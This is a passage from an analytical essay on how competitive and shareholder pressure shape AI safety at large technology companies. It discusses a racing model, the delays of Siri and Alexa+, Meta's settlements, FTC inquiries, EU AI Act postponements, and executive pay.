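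Anthropic was open about the commercial pressure. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

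The criticism grew in November 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic had argued in February that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

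That argument assumes that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that Anthropic does more good by staying among the leaders. A company with so much to gain from continuing is badly placed to judge either assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the reasoning behind such races, arguing that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Still, a promise protects no one if the company will break it as soon as keeping it hurts the business, so Anthropic was arguably right to withdraw this one before it was tested.

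The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, as had the younger companies Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models. Making this comparison is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if each company accepts slightly more risk than the last, the whole industry can end up with a low standard that no company chose.

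### How rivalry alone lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can have this effect even without shareholders. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

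Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

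s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

The table shows results from the model's formulas with μ set to 1. "Private" means each team knows only its own capability, and "public" means every team knows everyone's.

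| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk, nothing known | Disaster risk, private | Disaster risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More information raises the risk here because teams can see when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are closest to the public case. However, *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that information can also reduce the danger, because rivals who discover that they are far apart will compete less.

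This model doesn't include share prices or a company's age, but growth pressure could enter it by making companies mind losing more. If that pressure raised e from 0.5 to 0.6 for two teams that knew nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 17%. Maturity could make a company mind losing more or less. Alphabet has a lot to lose if another company's AI replaces web search, while Apple can sell phones no matter who builds the best model.

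The model makes the extreme assumptions that the winner takes everything and that any disaster is total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low but stop if it is high. Companies may therefore race hardest when they underestimate the danger.

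A company's position in the race may matter more than its age. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous actions. Google's behaviour fits this, since it held its chatbot back while it was ahead and launched Bard once it had fallen behind. However, the participants were playing a game and had no reviewers or lawyers to restrain them.

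Rivalry also makes it harder to learn from comparing companies. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models companies that choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. In the outcomes it examines, they all choose the same level of safety, even if they weigh the risks differently. So even if only mature companies felt growth pressure, they could lead young ones to lower their safety too, and the two groups would look equally careless. The large differences in the ratings suggest that real companies don't match each other so closely, but their shared retreat from promises to pause fits the model better.

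### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple presented a new version of Siri that would use information in people's messages and emails and carry out tasks in their apps. Apple's shares rose about 7% the next day. In March 2025 Apple said the new Siri would take longer than planned. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later said the first version had worked, but not reliably enough to release, so Apple was rebuilding it on a different design.

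Holding back an unreliable product is a form of care, but Apple has not always been cautious with AI. In late 2024 it released a feature that summarised news alerts. One summary falsely attributed to the BBC a report that a murder suspect had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

Weak technology explains Apple's delay better than safety caution does. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those for Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. If Apple had only been waiting for its own model to pass final safety tests, it would not have needed Google's.

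Apple's AI spending is low because it earns most of its money from devices and can offer other companies' AI on them. This business model doesn't explain why the new Siri was delayed, because a company content to wait had no reason to advertise it in 2024. Growth pressure may have led Apple to promise the new Siri too early, as Microsoft did with Recall, but it did not lead Apple to release it too early.

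The delay cost shareholders little. Apple's shares fell about 5% on the next full trading day, but the Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell 4%. In the year to September 2025, Apple spent only about $13 billion on capital expenditure and about $90 billion on buying back its shares. This use of cash is close to what Jensen recommended for a mature company with a surplus.

Investors eventually rewarded this restraint. Apple's shares rose 15% in July 2026, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported, and were up 23% for the year. Microsoft's were down 21% and Meta's 9.8%. Apple was probably not limiting its spending to please investors, because it had also kept spending low in the first half of 2025, when its shares fell about 18%. That fall was partly over tariffs and partly because investors thought Apple was behind in AI.

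Apple shows that a mature company can resist the pressure to spend, but it would be hard for all the others to do the same. Apple can buy models only because Google and other companies have paid to develop them. The AI boom has also raised the price of memory chips, so Apple has had to charge more for some of its computers and tablets.

### Amazon's rebuilt Alexa

Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a large language model in September 2023. It presented the finished product, Alexa+, in February 2025 and gradually invited people to use it. Everyone in the United States could use it by February 2026.

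Amazon has shown some signs of caution. Rohit Prasad, then its head of artificial general intelligence, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that Alexa would have to almost never make up answers before it could be released. Amazon had good reason to set a high standard, because people use Alexa to control lights, heating and door locks. A misunderstood request could unlock the wrong door, which is more serious than the bad answer a chatbot would usually give.

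Weak technology may also explain the delay of Alexa+. Language models can hold a conversation, but they were less dependable than the old Alexa at simple jobs such as setting a timer. Former employees told Fortune in 2024 that the team lacked data and advanced chips and suffered from bureaucracy, which Amazon disputed. Poor reliability in a voice assistant is both a technical and a safety problem, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether caution or technical trouble caused the delay. The gradual release is better evidence of care than the delay, since a company held up only by its technology could have opened Alexa+ to everyone as soon as it worked.

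Amazon's business model gave it another reason to wait. Alexa was free and already losing money, and a language model makes each answer more expensive. Amazon addressed this by including Alexa+ in Prime, its paid membership, and charging other customers for full access.

Amazon was spending record amounts on data centres while Alexa+ was late, so it was not slow in general. Investors can see its cloud sales every quarter, but not Alexa's results, so growth pressure could have hurried the cloud business without affecting Alexa. Differences in competition may also explain the pattern. ChatGPT threatened Google Search directly, while no rival was close to taking over the smart speaker, and chatbots ran on the iPhone instead of replacing it. Both explanations fit the different speeds of these products better than maturity does, since Amazon, Apple and Google are all mature companies.

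### The same fault at a larger scale

A mature company can be as careful as a young one and still harm far more people because its products have more users. Suppose a fault seriously harms one in every million users. It would harm 10 people if the product had 10 million users, and 2,000 if it had 2 billion, about as many as Google's AI Overviews had in 2025.

Testing also prevents more cases per dollar at the larger company. If an extra $10 million of testing would halve the rate, the smaller company would prevent five cases, at $2 million each, and the larger company would prevent 1,000, at $10,000 each. The larger company should therefore keep testing long after a small company could reasonably stop. The Future of Life Institute deliberately applies the same standards to companies of any size, so a mature company with the same grade as a young one may be doing less than it should, given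 its reach.

Young companies can also have wide reach. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, far more than Meta's Muse attracted in its first six weeks. If wider reach calls for more care, OpenAI needed to be more careful with ChatGPT than Meta did with Muse at its launch. But mature companies can reach new users much more suddenly. ChatGPT gained its users over three years, which gave OpenAI time to find faults while fewer people were exposed to them. Within a few days, Google or Meta can add a feature to a product with billions of users, many of whom never asked for it.

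Some of the worst risks hardly depend on the number of users. A capable enough model might help one person make a biological weapon, even if its developer had few other customers. Young and mature companies need equally strong safeguards against that. Most of the written policies that Stelling and colleagues rated focus on such catastrophes, so their scores are weak evidence about everyday faults, where a mature company's large number of users matters most.

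## What restrains a company under pressure to grow?

Lawsuits have changed large technology companies' products more clearly than regulation, shareholder votes or pay rules have, though mostly in social media rather than AI. Each of these restraints could work by making harm harder for managers to ignore, as unions, insurance premiums and government customers seem to have done for workplace injuries.

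### Meta's agreement over teenagers' safety

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled claims by nearly all US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. The agreement concerns social media, not AI. Meta denies the claims and put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years (Meta, 2026). About $12.7 billion of that is certain, and Meta owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay matching amounts. Other published totals are lower, partly because they leave out a separate deal with Texas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*.

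The agreement requires Meta to make several changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., except to messages
- no notifications at night, and few during school hours
- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the choice of a feed that Meta's algorithms have not personalised

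Meta must also estimate users' ages. Within a year, any age check it buys from another company must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that adults will have to take these checks too, and that the agreement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may wrongly treat as teenagers.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement for five years, but the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to a researcher who spoke to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The agreement also doesn't cover infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as a person scrolls.

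Meta earns money from the time people spend on its apps, yet it has agreed to cap that time for teenagers. This is good evidence that liability can change product decisions, but it is less clear whether the money drove this one. Meta recorded a charge of $9.9 billion, about two weeks of revenue, and left its spending plans unchanged when it announced the deal. The charge is roughly the present value, at 5% a year, of ten equal payments totaling $12.7 billion. Meta may have been more worried about the evidence coming out at the trial, or about the many similar lawsuits still to come.

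Meta's shares rose as much as 7% after the October results that included the charge, The Straits Times reported. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the settlement, because Meta had told them in August to expect a charge of about $10 billion. Revenue also beat expectations. Without the charge, Meta would have earned $7.40 a share instead of $3.83, according to Gerut.

The conditional terms address the risk that a careful company will lose customers to a less careful one. If rivals accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the nightly block grows from six hours to nine. Meta has an interest in restricting YouTube and TikTok, but teenagers also benefit if they can't simply switch apps. Courts find it harder to arrange similar rules for rivals. Hendrix (2026) reported in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that a judge in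 a separate case declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because doing so could unreasonably damage Meta's ability to compete.

### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico did not join the national agreement. It has won two cases against Meta, only one of which involves AI.

| Case | Subject | Amount | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agreement, August 2026 | Teenagers' safety on social media | About $18 billion, partly conditional | No ban on romantic chats with minors |
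| New Mexico, March and August 2026 | Child exploitation and mental health | $942 million | Restrictions, in New Mexico only |
| New Mexico, October 2026 | Data privacy | $25 billion | Not covered |

The $25 billion penalty concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A jury found that Meta had deceived users about privacy, and the judge set the penalty under consumer protection law, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Katz (2026) reported in *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case* that Meta plans to appeal.

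The penalty is so large because the jury counted more than 43 million violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed nearly $220 billion, so the judge charged less than $600 per violation. An appeals court may still find the total excessive, since ComplexDiscovery puts the Cambridge Analytica part of the national agreement at only $459 million for all the states involved. Meta's shares still rose that evening, hours after the order came out, which suggests investors doubted Meta would pay the full amount or cared more about its growth.

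Even a huge penalty may deter little if it comes years later. The scandal became public in 2018, eight years before the order. If Meta had then put the chance of this penalty at one in ten and discounted it at 9% a year, the expected cost would have been about $1.25 billion. Managers who expected to sell their shares long before 2026 had even less reason to worry.

### Whether liability reaches AI products

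The smaller New Mexico case restricts Meta's AI most directly. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the court had banned romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and that the national agreement lacked such a ban (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). But PBS reported that the order sets Meta no deadline and that the company has said it will appeal.

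The other two cases could affect AI indirectly. If a court counted a false claim about an AI product's safety as a separate violation for each user, even modest penalties would add up to a very large sum. For example, a penalty of $580 for each of the 10 million people who tried Muse in its first six weeks would total $5.8 billion. Colorado's attorney general has called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media, and MLex expects states to put more pressure on AI companies.

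AI companies may also have a weaker legal defence than social networks. Section 230 of a 1996 US law protects online services from many claims over what their users post. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), the state's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically protect these services from claims about the design of their own products. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so the company would find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible for them.

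In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including a 14-year-old boy's suicide. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. While the lawsuits were under way, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parties did not publish the settlement terms, so other companies can't tell how much a similar failure would cost them.

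Meta's recent decisions also fit the idea that liability makes companies more careful. It suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial. When it launched its Muse agent 13 days after the national settlement, it limited access to adults. But Meta had other reasons to keep children away from an agent that handles money and email.

Liability can also discourage safety work. At the New Mexico trial, the state used Meta's own chatbot tests as evidence against it. A company that expects this may test less or record less, unless courts also punish companies for failing to look for risks.

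### Inquiries in the United States and delay in Europe

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions, how they limit harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders went to two of the five mature companies, Alphabet and Meta (with a separate order for Meta's Instagram), and to OpenAI, Character.AI, Snap and xAI. The FTC cannot impose a fine through this kind of study, but it can use what it learns to bring a case.

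The FTC's questions covered how companies choose between engagement and safety, which investors cannot see. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters the following month, but by then Reuters had exposed Meta's chatbot rules and senators had demanded an investigation, so the change can't be attributed to the FTC alone.

The 2026 inquiry is more forceful but has so far focused on young companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said it had sent demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Neither report names Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Apple as a target. If the inquiry makes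 only Anthropic and OpenAI slow down, mature companies could gain customers without becoming more careful.

The European Union set its requirements in advance but has postponed some of the most demanding. Its AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

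The European Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready. That is a fair reason for some delay, but companies that had prepared early gained no advantage over those that had waited. If companies expect further delays, they have less reason to prepare for the new dates.

The postponement has a limited effect on the products discussed here, because a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system and developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Fines for breaching those duties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for a company with Alphabet's $400 billion. In the launch game described earlier, a fine of that size would easily make testing the better choice if it were certain. A one-in-five chance of the fine would add an expected cost of $2.4 billion, which, together with the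 $3 billion recall cost in that example, would be just enough to favor testing.

Regulators can act quickly when a harm is easy to measure, and a price is much easier to check than a model's behaviour. Microsoft offered refunds within about a week of the Australian lawsuit over Copilot pricing.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can vote to ask a company to report on its AI risks, but these votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. In 2025, shareholders proposed reports on AI at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Several proposals were about how the companies obtain training data, and one at Meta was about deepfakes and child exploitation. None of the proposals won a majority.

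Vote totals understate outside support for shareholder proposals at companies that founders control. In 2024, about 17% of votes at Meta backed a report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation. The board opposed the proposal, and Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes. If he voted against it, more than two-fifths of the remaining votes were in favour. At Microsoft, which no founder controls, a proposal on AI training data won about 36% in December 2024. Outside shareholders at the two companies may therefore have been about equally concerned, although the proposals were different. Support was lower at Amazon, where a 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI won less than 10%.

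Companies could also block shareholder proposals more easily in 2026. The SEC's staff stopped ruling on most requests to leave proposals off the ballot that season, so companies could more often decide for themselves whether to exclude them.

Even a successful vote might change little, because most of these proposals ask for a report, which a company can publish while cutting less visible safety work. Shareholders also have mixed motives. Those who sold Alphabet's shares in 2026 objected to its spending and slowing growth, and there is no sign that they wanted more testing.

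### Pay that takes longer to arrive

Longer vesting makes managers wait longer before they can sell the shares they receive as pay. In Aghion and Stein's model, this lowers α, the weight managers put on the current share price. In the earlier example with safety added, $1 of safety work must prevent $2.68 of later losses when α is 0.5. Cutting α to 0.1 would lower that amount to $1.19.

Research suggests that the timing of executives' pay affects company decisions. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that when more of the chief executive's shares were about to vest, companies invested less and were more likely to beat profit forecasts narrowly. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's opportunities at the time. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) linked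 vesting to more share buybacks and acquisitions, followed by poor returns over the next few years.

Shareholders can sometimes get a company to tie executive pay to long-term results. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) compared companies where shareholder proposals for such pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed later performed better and invested more in innovation.

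None of these studies measured AI safety. They imply that longer vesting would raise investment, so it is a better remedy for hurried launches than for excessive spending on data centres. Amazon, for example, plans more capital expenditure in 2026 than any of the other four companies, even though Jassy's main share award, from 2021, vests over ten years.

Executives who have to wait can still find risk attractive. Suppose a share costs $600, and a project has a 10% chance of raising it to $1,800 and a 90% chance of lowering it to $450. The average price would be $585, so shareholders should refuse the project. But an executive with an option to buy at $1,116, the lowest price in Meta's new plan, would gain $684 a share if the project succeeded and lose nothing on the option if it failed. Shares with a long holding period would give that executive more reason to refuse.

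None of the five companies appears to tie a set part of its executives' pay to AI safety. Microsoft comes closest. It announced on 3 May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting cybersecurity goals. Nadella later asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

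Microsoft announced the insecure Recall feature 17 days after introducing this pay rule. That was too soon for the rule to have influenced the design, but the company still had time to stop the announcement.

A bonus for AI safety would also be hard to design. If it rewarded executives for having few reported incidents, they would have a reason to discourage reports, and if it rewarded completed tests, staff might choose easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument supports having a separate safety team on fixed salaries, which would avoid both problems.
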